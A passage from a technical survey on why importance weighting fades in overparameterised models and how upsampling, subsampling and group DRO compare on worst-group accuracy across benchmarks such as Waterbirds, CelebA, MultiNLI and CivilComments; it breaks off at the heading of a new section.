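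In experiments that preceded the theory, *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that upweighting strongly affected neural networks early in training, but that the effect faded. For most of the weight ratios tried, between 256:1 and 1:256, the networks eventually became indistinguishable from ones trained without weights. An L2 penalty restored part of the effect, but dropout did not.

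The explanation starts with linear classifiers and the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-z})$. Here $z = \theta \cdot x$ is the score of an example whose input has been multiplied by its label, +1 or −1, so that a positive score means a correct answer. Data are separable if some linear classifier gives every example a positive score. Doubling that classifier's parameters then doubles every score and lowers every loss, so under gradient descent the parameters grow without limit. Their direction settles, however, on the maximum-margin classifier, which maximises the lowest score for parameters of a given length:

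$$\max_{\|\theta\|=1} \; \min_i \; \theta\cdot x_i .$$

This formula contains no weights. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains why. A weight of 5 is equivalent to five copies of the example, and copies do not change the lowest score. The same reasoning applies to upsampling.

For large scores $z$, the logistic loss is close to $e^{-z}$, so multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives roughly $e^{-(z-\log w)}$. Upweighting gives each waterbird on land a weight of 21.4, which therefore has about the same effect as subtracting 3.1 from that image's score. This matters when scores are around 2, but hardly at all when they are in the hundreds.

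An example with two training points shows the consequence. Each point's three coordinates are a core feature, a shortcut and a detail that a model can use to memorise the example. After multiplying each point by its label (±1), the majority point is (1, 3, 0) and the minority point is (1, −3, 4). The shortcut is three times as strong as the core feature and predicts the wrong label for the minority point. The table compares a classifier that uses only the core feature with the maximum-margin classifier, each scaled so that both training points score 1.

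| | Core feature only | Maximum margin |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | (1, 0, 0) | (0.265, 0.245, 0.367) |
| Score of the majority training point | 1 | 1 |
| Score of the minority training point | 1 | 1 |
| Score of a new minority point, (1, −3, 0) | 1 | −0.47 |
| Margin (lowest training score divided by length of θ) | 1 | 1.94 |

Both classifiers fit the training data. The new minority point lacks the memorised detail, so the maximum-margin classifier must rely on the other two features. The core feature adds only 0.265 to its score and the shortcut adds −0.735, so it misclassifies the point. Gradient descent approaches this classifier for any fixed positive weights, because its margin is almost twice as large as the other classifier's.

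The weights do matter during training. Suppose training starts from zero and takes very small steps. With a weight of 100 on the minority point, the model classifies the new minority point correctly until the majority point's score reaches about 2, compared with about 0.3 with equal weights. Early stopping can therefore preserve a benefit that further training would remove.

### What the theorems assume

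Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved the result for fixed weights between 1/M and M, where M > 1 is some constant. Their general conditions are an exponential-tailed loss, such as the logistic loss, and a model that is smooth and homogeneous in its parameters. Homogeneous means that multiplying all the parameters by $c$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $c$, which rules out bias terms in a neural network.

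For a linear classifier on separable data, the gap to the maximum-margin direction shrinks slowly, at a rate of $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps. Halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The weights affect only the constant factor in this rate. If the data are not separable, the weights have a lasting effect on the part that no linear classifier can separate.

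Xu and colleagues prove a weaker result for neural networks. They consider the network that minimises the weighted loss plus a penalty on parameter size, and let the penalty shrink to zero. If the network can separate the data, its margin approaches the largest possible value whatever the weights. Two networks with the same margin can still make different predictions on new examples, so the result does not prove that upweighting leaves a network's predictions unchanged.

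This theory does not cover group DRO, because group DRO changes its weights during training. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to any method that minimises a weighted average of the losses, even if the weights change at every step. The main assumption is that each example's weight converges to a positive constant.

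The argument is easiest to follow for linear regression with the squared loss, more parameters than examples and linearly independent inputs. Each step of gradient descent adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters, and the weights on the examples affect only the multiples. The models that training can reach from a given starting point therefore lie in a space with as many dimensions as there are examples. Exactly one of them fits every label, so if the training loss goes to zero, every method ends at that model, whatever weights it uses.

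The table lists the main results. All of them concern gradient descent on the full training set with a small enough learning rate, except the second, which concerns the minimiser of the penalised loss.

| Result | Model and data | Loss | Weights | What the weights cannot change in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, linear | Linear classifier, separable data | Exponential tail | Fixed, between 1/M and M | Direction of the parameters |
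| Xu and colleagues, nonlinear | Smooth, homogeneous network that separates the data; penalty shrinking to zero | Exponential tail | Fixed, between 1/M and M | Size of the margin |
| Zhai and colleagues, linear regression | More parameters than examples, linearly independent inputs | Squared | Each converges to a positive constant | The parameters |
| Zhai and colleagues, wide networks | Fully connected network with smooth activations, width tending to infinity | Squared | Each converges to a positive constant | Predictions on new inputs |
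| Zhai and colleagues, linear classification | Linearly independent inputs | Logistic | Each converges to a positive constant | Direction of the parameters |

The wide-network result holds because each parameter of a very wide network changes so little during training that the network behaves like a linear model. The result does not extend to the logistic loss without regularisation, because the parameters then grow without limit and the linear approximation fails.

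Zhai and colleagues assume, without proof, that the weights of group DRO converge. They tested this in an experiment with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, in which ERM, upweighting and group DRO all reached the same linear model. The assumption is plausible for the squared loss. Group DRO's weights depend on each group's accumulated loss, and in linear regression the losses usually shrink fast enough for that total to converge. With the logistic loss, they shrink only about as fast as $1/t$, so the total keeps growing. Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment for small groups, $C/\sqrt{n_g}$, breaks the assumption. It stays constant while the losses vanish, so it keeps moving weight to the smallest group until the other groups have almost none.

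Adding a weak L2 penalty does not make reweighting effective. Zhai and colleagues proved that if a wide network trained with a penalty still gets its squared training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most the order of √ε. In the six-image experiment, the three methods reached the same solution with a penalty of 0.1 but different solutions with a penalty of 10, which kept the training loss above zero. The penalty has to be strong enough to prevent the network from fitting the training data closely, which agrees with the benchmark experiments in which group DRO needed strong regularisation.

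### Memorisation costs and the case for subsampling

If weights make no difference, something else must determine whether an overparameterised model relies on the shortcut. In their work on overparameterisation, Sagawa and colleagues argue that it depends on how many examples the model would still have to memorise under each rule.

In their model, each example has one core feature, one shortcut feature and $N$ coordinates of pure noise. The core feature is centred on the label and the shortcut on the spurious attribute, but the core feature is much noisier. When $N$ is large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular, so a model can memorise a training example by using its noise to correct its score, with almost no effect on other predictions. Each example memorised this way makes the parameter vector longer. The maximum-margin classifier has the shortest parameter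 vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1, so it favours solutions that need less memorisation.

A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the $n_{\min}$ minority examples, so its squared length grows with $n_{\min}$. A model that uses the core feature has to memorise every example on which that feature is misleading. These make up a constant fraction of the dataset, so its squared length grows with $n$. When the minority is small enough, the model that uses the shortcut therefore has the smaller length.

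In Waterbirds, a rule based on the background leaves 240 of the 4,795 training images to memorise. If a rule based on the bird misjudged 10% of the images, perhaps because some birds are hard to make out, it would leave about 480. Upweighting changes neither number. Subsampling to 56 images per group reduces them to 112 for the background rule and about 22 for the bird rule, so using the core feature then requires less memorisation.

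The formal theorem assumes a much greater imbalance than Waterbirds has, which is 19 majority images per minority image. With at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, at least 100 minority examples and enough noise coordinates, the maximum-margin classifier's worst-group error is at least 2/3 with high probability, which is worse than guessing. With no noise coordinates and no noise in the shortcut, the worst-group error of a model trained with upweighting falls below 1/4 as the dataset grows. Sagawa and colleagues' simulations showed the same pattern at 9 to 1, so the effect probably doesn't require the extreme ratio used in the proof.

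A classifier can still use a shortcut after subsampling. In the two-point example above, the groups are already equal in size and the core feature has no noise, but the maximum-margin classifier uses the shortcut because the shortcut feature is so strong.

A different argument for subsampling asks how much any method could gain from the discarded data. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022) studies the minimax excess risk: the error above that of the best possible classifier, for the best learning method on the hardest problem in a given class. When the imbalance is between the labels themselves, this risk is at least

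$$\frac{1}{600}\cdot\frac{1}{n_{\min}^{1/3}}.$$

The bound is numerically tiny, but its scaling is informative. It does not depend on the number of majority examples, so no amount of extra majority data can push the worst-case error below it. Halving it takes eight times as many minority examples. Undersampling, also called subsampling, is optimal in this minimax sense. However, the guarantee concerns the hardest problems, where majority examples may be almost useless for learning about the minority. Waterbirds is easier, because a model can still learn what landbirds look like from images of them on land.

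Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, calculated typical error instead of worst-case error. They studied regression on random features, which resembles a two-layer network with a fixed first layer, and let the two groups follow different linear rules. Subsampling improved predictions for the minority most when the rules differed strongly and the imbalance was large. When the rules were similar and the model was very large, subsampling did slightly worse than ERM on all the data, because the discarded examples would have helped. They compared subsampling with ERM, not with upweighting, but since only the last layer is trained, upweighting would by Zhai and colleagues' argument reach the same solution as ERM once the model fits the data.

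Maity and colleagues also found that larger models did not harm the minority under ERM, which seems to contradict Sagawa and colleagues. But the settings differ, because Maity and colleagues' groups have different true rules and no shortcut feature, and their main results are for regression. When they simulated classification, larger models did harm the minority if the two groups' rules pointed in sufficiently different directions.

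### Losses that keep the weights effective

Wang and colleagues blame the loss function for the disappearing weights, not the size of the model. They replace the exponential tail of the logistic loss with a polynomial one, such as $1/z$ for large scores. Multiplying $1/z$ by $w$ has the same effect as dividing the score by $w$, and this effect does not fade as scores grow. For linearly separable data, they proved that gradient descent on the $1/z$ version approaches the direction that solves

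$$\min_{\|\theta\|=1} \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\theta\cdot x_i}, \qquad \theta\cdot x_i > 0 \text{ for all } i.$$

The solution now depends on the weights. In the two-point example, the classifier labels the new minority point correctly once the minority weight exceeds about 10.

The best weight for minority examples may be much larger than the usual choice, the ratio of majority to minority examples. Wang and colleagues analysed two classes whose examples form separate clusters in a very high-dimensional space, with τ majority examples for each minority example. Under suitable conditions, the error on balanced test data tends to zero if the minority weight is about τ³, because that balances the two classes' gradients. The maximum-margin classifier's error is at least 1/8 when the imbalance is severe enough. At the 19-to-1 ratio of Waterbirds, τ³ is about 6,900, whereas ordinary upweighting would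 use 19.

Their experiments with neural networks support the main idea. They trained networks on a small part of CelebA and on an imbalanced set of cat and dog pictures until the networks fitted every training image. With weights, the polynomial loss beat the standard loss by up to 9 percentage points in test accuracy. Raising the weights to a higher power helped further, but training became unstable beyond a power of 2 on CelebA and 1.5 on the cats and dogs. When they stopped training early, the standard loss closed much of the gap, and on CelebA the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

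Another way to keep the weights effective is to train the model to give minority examples higher scores. Lai and Muthukumar (2024), in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error*, studied linear models that fit a score of $1/\Delta$ instead of 1, with a smaller Δ for the minority. They call these adjustments importance weights, but the adjustments rescale the targets and not the losses, so different adjustments produce different models even when each model fits the data perfectly.

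Lai and Muthukumar proved upper and lower bounds on each group's error that match up to constants. When the core and shortcut features are equally strong, each group's error has the form $e^{-cE}$, where $c$ is a positive constant, so the error falls as $E$ grows. Without adjustment, $E$ is proportional to $n_{\text{maj}}^2$ for the majority and $n_{\min}^2$ for the minority. When the adjustment parameter Δ is set to each group's share of the data, $E$ is proportional to $n_{\text{maj}}\,n_{\min}$ for both. At 19 to 1, this makes the minority's $E$ 19 times as large and the majority's 19 times as small, which improves robustness but lowers average accuracy. In a simulation with 190 majority and 10 minority examples, stronger adjustment lowered the worst-group error only until Δ reached the minority's share, after which the majority became the worst group.

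These bounds require at least on the order of $n^2 \log n$ dimensions and a strong core feature. In that setting, an L2 penalty changes only the constants in the bounds, though it did lower worst-group error in the simulations.

### Groups with noisy labels

Even if the weights work as intended, group DRO can upweight the wrong group. It keeps putting more weight on a group whose loss stays high whatever the model, for example because its labels are partly random.

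Suppose 30% of the labels in one group are flipped at random. The lowest average logistic loss any model can reach on that group without memorising the labels is 0.61. A second group has clean labels and a lowest possible loss of 0.05. A parameter θ between 0 and 1 trades off the two groups' losses, which are 0.61 + 0.4θ² on the noisy group and 0.05 + 0.4(1 − θ)² on the clean one.

| | Loss on the noisy group | Loss on the clean group |
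|---|---|---|
| Group DRO (θ = 0) | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Equal weights (θ = 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.15 |

Group DRO puts all its weight on the noisy group, which lowers the loss there from 0.71 to 0.61 but raises the loss on the clean group by 0.30. This is correct under its objective, which is to minimise the worst group's loss, but few users would want the result.

One remedy is to minimise the largest regret, the gap between a group's loss and the lowest loss achievable on that group:

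$$\min_\theta \max_g \big\{ L_g(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} L_g(\theta') \big\}.$$

In the example, this gives θ = 0.5. But the lowest achievable loss is unknown, and a model trained only on 56 images would estimate it poorly. Oren and colleagues' correction for the difficulty of each topic used a rough substitute for that loss.

Regularisation makes it harder to stop group DRO from overweighting a group with noisy labels. A model that memorises the flipped labels has almost no training loss on that group, so group DRO stops upweighting it, but the weights then have little effect on any group. A penalty strong enough to keep the weights effective also prevents the model from memorising the flipped labels, so those labels still raise the group's loss.

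Upsampling does not respond to losses, so noisy labels cannot increase an example's weight in this way, but it does repeat any mislabelled examples in a small group. In *Fairness-Enhancing Data Augmentation Methods for Worst-Group Accuracy*, Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2025) analysed upweighting and subsampling, with and without label noise, for models in which only the last layer is retrained. They assume that the model's internal representations of each group follow a Gaussian distribution, and observe that both methods rely heavily on well-labelled groups.

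### How closely the theory matches practice

The theory fits last-layer retraining best. The rest of the network is fixed, so the model is linear in the parameters being trained and the logistic loss is convex in them. The convex equivalence therefore applies if the parameters are bounded. The maximum-margin result applies if the representations are separable and training runs long enough.

Full networks fit the theory's assumptions less closely. Zhai and colleagues study wide networks whose internal features hardly change during training, whereas ordinary networks learn new ones. They acknowledge that their results may not carry over to ordinary networks. Their smoothness condition also excludes ReLU, the most common activation function, and Xu and colleagues' homogeneity condition excludes bias terms.

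Training time matters at least as much. The theorems describe the limit of training, which a weighted linear model approaches only logarithmically, and practitioners often stop long before reaching it. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with unregularised networks, group DRO and ERM had the same worst-group accuracy on CelebA, 41.1%, as the theory would suggest. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO reached 76.9% and ERM 60.0%, although both had fitted every training image.

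The proofs that weights stop mattering do not apply to models trained with early stopping or strong penalties, but weights may still fail to help these models. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small project that repeated some of Byrd and Lipton's experiments, found that an L2 penalty restored the effect of weights only when the training data were balanced. Zhai and colleagues report that on data from real applications, reweighting methods often fail to beat ERM significantly, even with early stopping.

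## Benchmark experiments with known groups

In theory, group weights lose their effect once a model fits its training data almost perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues ran into this problem in 2019 when they tested group DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, and they found that it needs much stronger regularisation than usual. In later experiments, group DRO often had only a small advantage over simpler forms of balancing.

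### Training until the model fits the data

Sagawa and colleagues used standard settings to fine-tune pretrained networks, a ResNet-50 for the two image datasets and the language model BERT for MultiNLI. Both ERM and group DRO reached at least 99% training accuracy in every group.

Group DRO then only matched ERM in worst-group test accuracy on CelebA and led by less than a point on MultiNLI, but it led by 17 points on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO brought no improvement at this stage, and do not discuss the Waterbirds result.

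The gap on Waterbirds is too large to come from the choice of test images. With 642 test images of waterbirds on land, the standard error of each figure is about 2 percentage points. It could still come from chance differences between training runs, which were not measured. Or group DRO may have led the network towards better features early in training, and some of this benefit may have remained after the network had fitted every training image.

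### Strong penalties and early stopping

Sagawa and colleagues then stopped the networks from fitting the training data so closely. They raised the L2 penalty 10,000-fold on Waterbirds and 1,000-fold on CelebA. In separate runs, they kept the usual penalty but ended training early, which on MultiNLI meant after three passes through the data. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Regularisation | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO |
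|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| Waterbirds | Strong L2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 95.7 | 96.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1 | 41.1 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| CelebA | Strong L2 penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
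| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

On the image datasets, the same regularisation that helped group DRO made ERM worse. Its training accuracy fell first on the smallest group. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the ERM network correctly classified only 20 of the 56 waterbirds on land (35.7%), its worst training group. The 36 misclassified images are 0.75% of the training set, so they barely affected the average loss. In group DRO, the same errors would be a 64% error rate on one group, and that group's weight would grow until the model improved. The group DRO network reached 97.5% training accuracy on its worst group under the same penalty.

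The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so high training accuracy on the small groups now carried over to new images. Only group DRO benefited, because only it had kept training accuracy high in every group.

The kind of regularisation matters too. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues tried seven L2 penalties, and none improved worst-group accuracy over BERT's default of no penalty. Only early stopping helped group DRO, and it left ERM almost unchanged.

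### Adjusting for small groups

With the strong penalty, the $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ adjustment for small groups raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, cutting worst-group errors by more than a third. Average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%, and average accuracy hardly changed. Generalisation gaps differed less between groups on CelebA, so the adjustment had less to correct.

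Group DRO also tolerated some inaccuracy in the group labels. In another experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person was wearing lipstick, and added four attributes unrelated to the shortcut, such as glasses and smiling. Combined with hair colour, these five attributes produced 64 groups instead of four. Worst-group accuracy on the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. Lipstick was closely related to gender, so the result does not show what happens when the dataset has no label closely related to the shortcut.

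### Group DRO compared with upsampling

In their main comparison, Sagawa and colleagues used worst-group validation accuracy to tune ERM, upsampling and group DRO separately. The standard errors in brackets reflect only the size of the test sets.

| Dataset | Measure | ERM | Upsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| Waterbirds | Average | 97.0 (0.2) | 95.1 (0.3) | 93.5 (0.3) |
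| CelebA | Worst group | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| CelebA | Average | 94.9 (0.2) | 92.9 (0.2) | 92.9 (0.2) |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |
| MultiNLI | Average | 82.8 (0.1) | 81.2 (0.1) | 81.4 (0.1) |

Upsampling achieved most of the improvement on the image datasets. Group DRO gained a further 5.6 percentage points on CelebA, but this is only about 10 of the 180 blond men in the test set and could be due to chance. Its 3.4-point lead on Waterbirds may come largely from the adjustment for small groups, which has no equivalent in upsampling. In the earlier experiments without the adjustment, group DRO scored 84.6% and 86.0%, below the 88.0% of tuned upsampling. But those runs were tuned less, so the comparison is only suggestive.

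Both methods lowered average accuracy. Group DRO reduced it by 3.5 points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, this more than doubled the average error rate, from 3.0% to 6.5%. But whether group DRO lowers average accuracy depends on how common each group is where the model is used. The Waterbirds average uses the training proportions, in which 95% of the birds are on the matching background. If all four groups were equally common, the ERM model's average accuracy could not exceed 90.9%, even if it were perfect on every group but its worst. The group DRO model's average would be at least 91.4%, its accuracy on its worst group.

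On MultiNLI, upsampling was less accurate than ERM both on average and on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that it overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. The group sizes make this plausible. Only 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word, but sampling the six groups equally raises their share of the draws to 50%. Each of the 1,521 entailments with a negation is drawn about 23 times per epoch, while each entailment without one is drawn about once every two epochs. The network is therefore trained much less on the ordinary sentence pairs that could teach it what entailment is. Group DRO can move weight back to those pairs if their loss becomes the highest.

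### Larger models

Strong regularisation and smaller models both make memorisation harder. In their 2020 work on overparameterisation, Sagawa and colleagues varied model size while upweighting the minority groups. For CelebA, they trained ten-layer ResNets with widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they trained logistic regressions on between 1 and 10,000 random features, computed from the output of a fixed, pretrained network.

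Larger models had lower average error but higher worst-group error. On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group in the test set, while networks large enough to fit all the training data misclassified more than 60%. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 random features, while models that fitted the training data had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%. With ERM, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds at every model size.

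Subsampling reversed the trend, so that larger models did better on the worst group as well as on average. A large CelebA network trained on equal-sized groups had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best upweighted network, which was the smallest. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%, although subsampling used only 3.4% of the training data. Both average errors were well above the 4.6% of the best ERM network.

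The 15.1% and 25.6% results differ in both balancing method and model size. Among large networks alone, the difference between methods is much greater, with 15.1% for subsampling and more than 60% for upweighting. This agrees with the theoretical argument that subsampling changes which solution requires the least memorisation, while upweighting does not.

In simulations by Sagawa and colleagues, increasing model size was harmful only when a clear shortcut and a large imbalance between groups occurred together. With 3,000 artificial examples, 90% of them in the majority groups, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while large models levelled off at about 55%. Large models did best when the researchers replaced the shortcut feature with noise, and also when the groups were equal in size.

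With upweighting, a strong L2 penalty reduced the harm from large model size but did not always remove it. On CelebA, a small network still had the lowest worst-group error, whereas on Waterbirds larger models did better once the penalty was strong enough. Subsampled models did well at most penalty strengths.

### A comparison with more tuning

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared group DRO with upsampling and subsampling of either groups or classes, to see whether group DRO was worth its extra complexity. For each method and dataset, they trained five times with each of 50 random combinations of learning rate, penalty and batch size. They chose the settings and stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over the five runs.

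| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 |
| Class upsampling | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 |
| Class subsampling | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 3.0 |
| Group upsampling | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 |
| Group subsampling | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 |
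| Group DRO | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 |

The three methods that used group labels in training performed about equally well on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI, by 8.4 points. Averaged over all four datasets, it beat group subsampling by 1.7 points, but without MultiNLI it would have been about a point behind. Idrissi and colleagues define group DRO without the adjustment for small groups, which may have lowered its accuracy on Waterbirds.

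On Waterbirds, ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.5%, compared with 63.7% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. On CelebA it reached 79.7%, compared with their 47.8%. The best ERM setting on CelebA used an L2 penalty of 0.1, the strength at which Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network had scored 37.8%, but with a learning rate ten times as high. A strong penalty therefore does not always give ERM poor worst-group accuracy. Much of the apparent benefit of group DRO on the image datasets depends on how thoroughly the researchers tuned ERM, and on whether they used group labels to tune it.

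The MultiNLI results also give a rough idea of how much noise remains after tuning. The dataset's three classes are almost equal in size, so class subsampling removes only about 300 of the 206,175 training examples. It should therefore match ERM, but the two scores differ by 2.7 points. Differences of this size elsewhere in the table are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

Group subsampling was also much faster, taking a median of 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 33 for group upsampling and 39 for group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying it first because it is fast and depends less on regularisation.

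They also point out that upsampling with early stopping resembles subsampling. Training for their best group-upsampling model on Waterbirds stopped after three epochs. By then it had used each image of a waterbird on land about 64 times, but had left more than a third of the images of landbirds on land unused.

### Balancing classes instead of groups

Class balancing leaves the group proportions within each class unchanged, so it changes the balance between groups only indirectly. The table shows how class upsampling affects the smallest group in each dataset, and how much worst-group accuracy improved over ERM in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments.

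| Smallest group | Share of draws, ERM | Share, class upsampling | Share, group upsampling | Gain, class upsampling | Gain, group upsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 2.5% | 25% | 0.6 points | 2.1 points |
| CelebA: blond men | 0.9% | 2.9% | 25% | 3.2 points | 4.6 points |
| MultiNLI: entailments with a negation | 0.7% | 0.7% | 16.7% | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |
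| CivilComments: toxic comments without an identity | 4.7% | 20.9% | 25% | 6.2 points | 10.7 points |

Class upsampling helped most on CivilComments, where it multiplied the smallest group's share by more than four, and least on MultiNLI, where it changed nothing. This suggests that it works largely by improving the balance between groups. However, the evidence covers only four datasets, and some of the gains are within the noise.

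Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) provide firmer evidence in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Retraining an ERM network's last layer on held-out examples can improve its worst-group accuracy, even when those examples are balanced only by class. Hill and colleagues varied the group balance of the data and found that retraining did no better than ERM when both used the same group balance, but did much better when the held-out set had better group balance. They conclude that class-balanced retraining works mainly because balancing the classes also makes the groups more balanced.

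The gains from class balancing can also disappear during training. In long training runs by LaBonte and colleagues, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed under class upsampling and class upweighting, and ended up no better than with ERM. They used common settings, but trained on CelebA for about three times as many steps as usual.

Idrissi and colleagues' results do not contradict this, because they stopped training at the best epoch, so a later collapse would not affect their final scores. In their training curves, class upsampling, group upsampling and group DRO similarly peaked early and then declined, while group subsampling stayed more stable.

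Balancing by group does not prevent the collapse either. In *Group Robustness under the Microscope*, a Georgia Tech master's thesis that builds on work by LaBonte and colleagues, Zhang (2025) repeated the experiment with groups instead of classes. Worst-group accuracy again dropped sharply on CelebA and CivilComments with both upsampling and upweighting, and it dropped on MultiNLI with upweighting.

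### When class subsampling backfires

Subsampling avoids repeated examples, but class subsampling can discard examples from minority groups. In Waterbirds, landbirds are the larger class. Cutting them from 3,682 images to 1,113, to match the waterbirds, also cuts the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. LaBonte and colleagues found that this lowered worst-group accuracy. In CelebA, the smallest group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class, so class subsampling keeps all 1,387 of them and triples their share of the data. On that dataset, it was the best class-balancing method the researchers tested.

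Idrissi and colleagues advise against class subsampling because in their experiments it never clearly beat ERM and was 10 points worse on CivilComments. On CelebA, it only matched their well-tuned ERM model. LaBonte and colleagues used standard settings instead of tuning them, which left balancing more room to improve on ERM.

LaBonte and colleagues also proposed a compromise called mixture balancing. It first discards examples from the larger class at random until the classes reach a chosen ratio, then upsamples the smaller class until both classes are sampled equally often. On CivilComments, the best ratio was 3 to 1. Each toxic comment is then sampled three times as often as each remaining non-toxic one, instead of nearly eight times as often under plain class upsampling. About 92,000 non-toxic comments remain, three times as many as under class subsampling.

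Mixture balancing beat the other class-balancing methods on Waterbirds, with a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%, and on CivilComments, with 77.6%. On CelebA, it reduced the collapse in worst-group accuracy but did not beat class subsampling, which reached 74.1%. Results were worse when LaBonte and colleagues skipped the first step of removing data and instead drew from all of it in a less extreme class ratio, because the classes remained partly unbalanced.

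The ratio is another setting to tune, but choosing it may not require group labels. LaBonte and colleagues found that selecting the method and ratio by worst-class accuracy led to the same choices as selecting them by worst-group accuracy on all three datasets.

Class balancing also changed the effect of model size. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks of several sizes and found that larger ones usually had better worst-group accuracy when the class-balancing method suited the dataset. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, larger networks did no better or did worse. Zhang reports that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with mixture balancing was 69.2% for a network with 3.4 million parameters and 81.1% for one with 88 million.

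This differs from Sagawa and colleagues' finding that larger models do worse with upweighting, but the experiments also differed. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers of modern pretrained networks, whereas Sagawa and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CelebA and only a logistic regression on Waterbirds. Pretraining may give a large network better core features, so that it relies less on the shortcut.

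### Which conditions matter most

Idrissi and colleagues measured how much each method depends on regularisation and on group labels for validation. In one test, they considered only models with a weak penalty and no early stopping. In another, they considered all the settings but chose among them by average validation accuracy, as someone without group labels would have to. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, averaged over the four datasets.

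| Method | Full tuning with group labels | Weak regularisation | Chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 64.1 | 57.9 |
| Class upsampling | 76.2 | 69.7 | 63.1 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6 | 61.1 | 45.2 |
| Group upsampling | 78.4 | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8 | 77.3 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 70.2 | 65.6 |

The clearest practical difference between these methods is how much they depend on strong regularisation. Without it, group upsampling and group DRO lost 10 to 12 points, while group subsampling lost only 1.5. Group upsampling and group DRO work if training stops early enough or a penalty keeps the model from fitting all its data. Group subsampling balances the data themselves, so it still works when the model fits every example.

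Group labels for validation made an even bigger difference. ERM with these labels scored 73.5%, while group DRO without them scored 65.6%, even though group DRO used group labels for all the training data. A practitioner who can get only a few group labels should therefore probably use them for validation.

Idrissi and colleagues suspect that group DRO beats simple balancing on MultiNLI because the shortcut covers so little of the data. Since most pairs contain no negation, the network has to learn other features anyway, and full balancing sacrifices too much useful data to remove a minor shortcut. Group DRO can instead shift the weights only as far as the losses require. However, the shortcut in CivilComments is also weak, and group DRO did no better there than group upsampling or subsampling. The explanation fits MultiNLI, but these four datasets do not establish a general rule for when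 group DRO is worth using instead of simple balancing.

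## Experiments that break one assumption at a time

The benchmark experiments tested group DRO and upsampling under good conditions. The researchers knew which shortcut to repair and had labels for it on every training example. Each group had at least 56 training examples, and the validation data contained enough minority examples to tune on. Other experiments remove one of these conditions, or occasionally two.

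### A handful of minority examples

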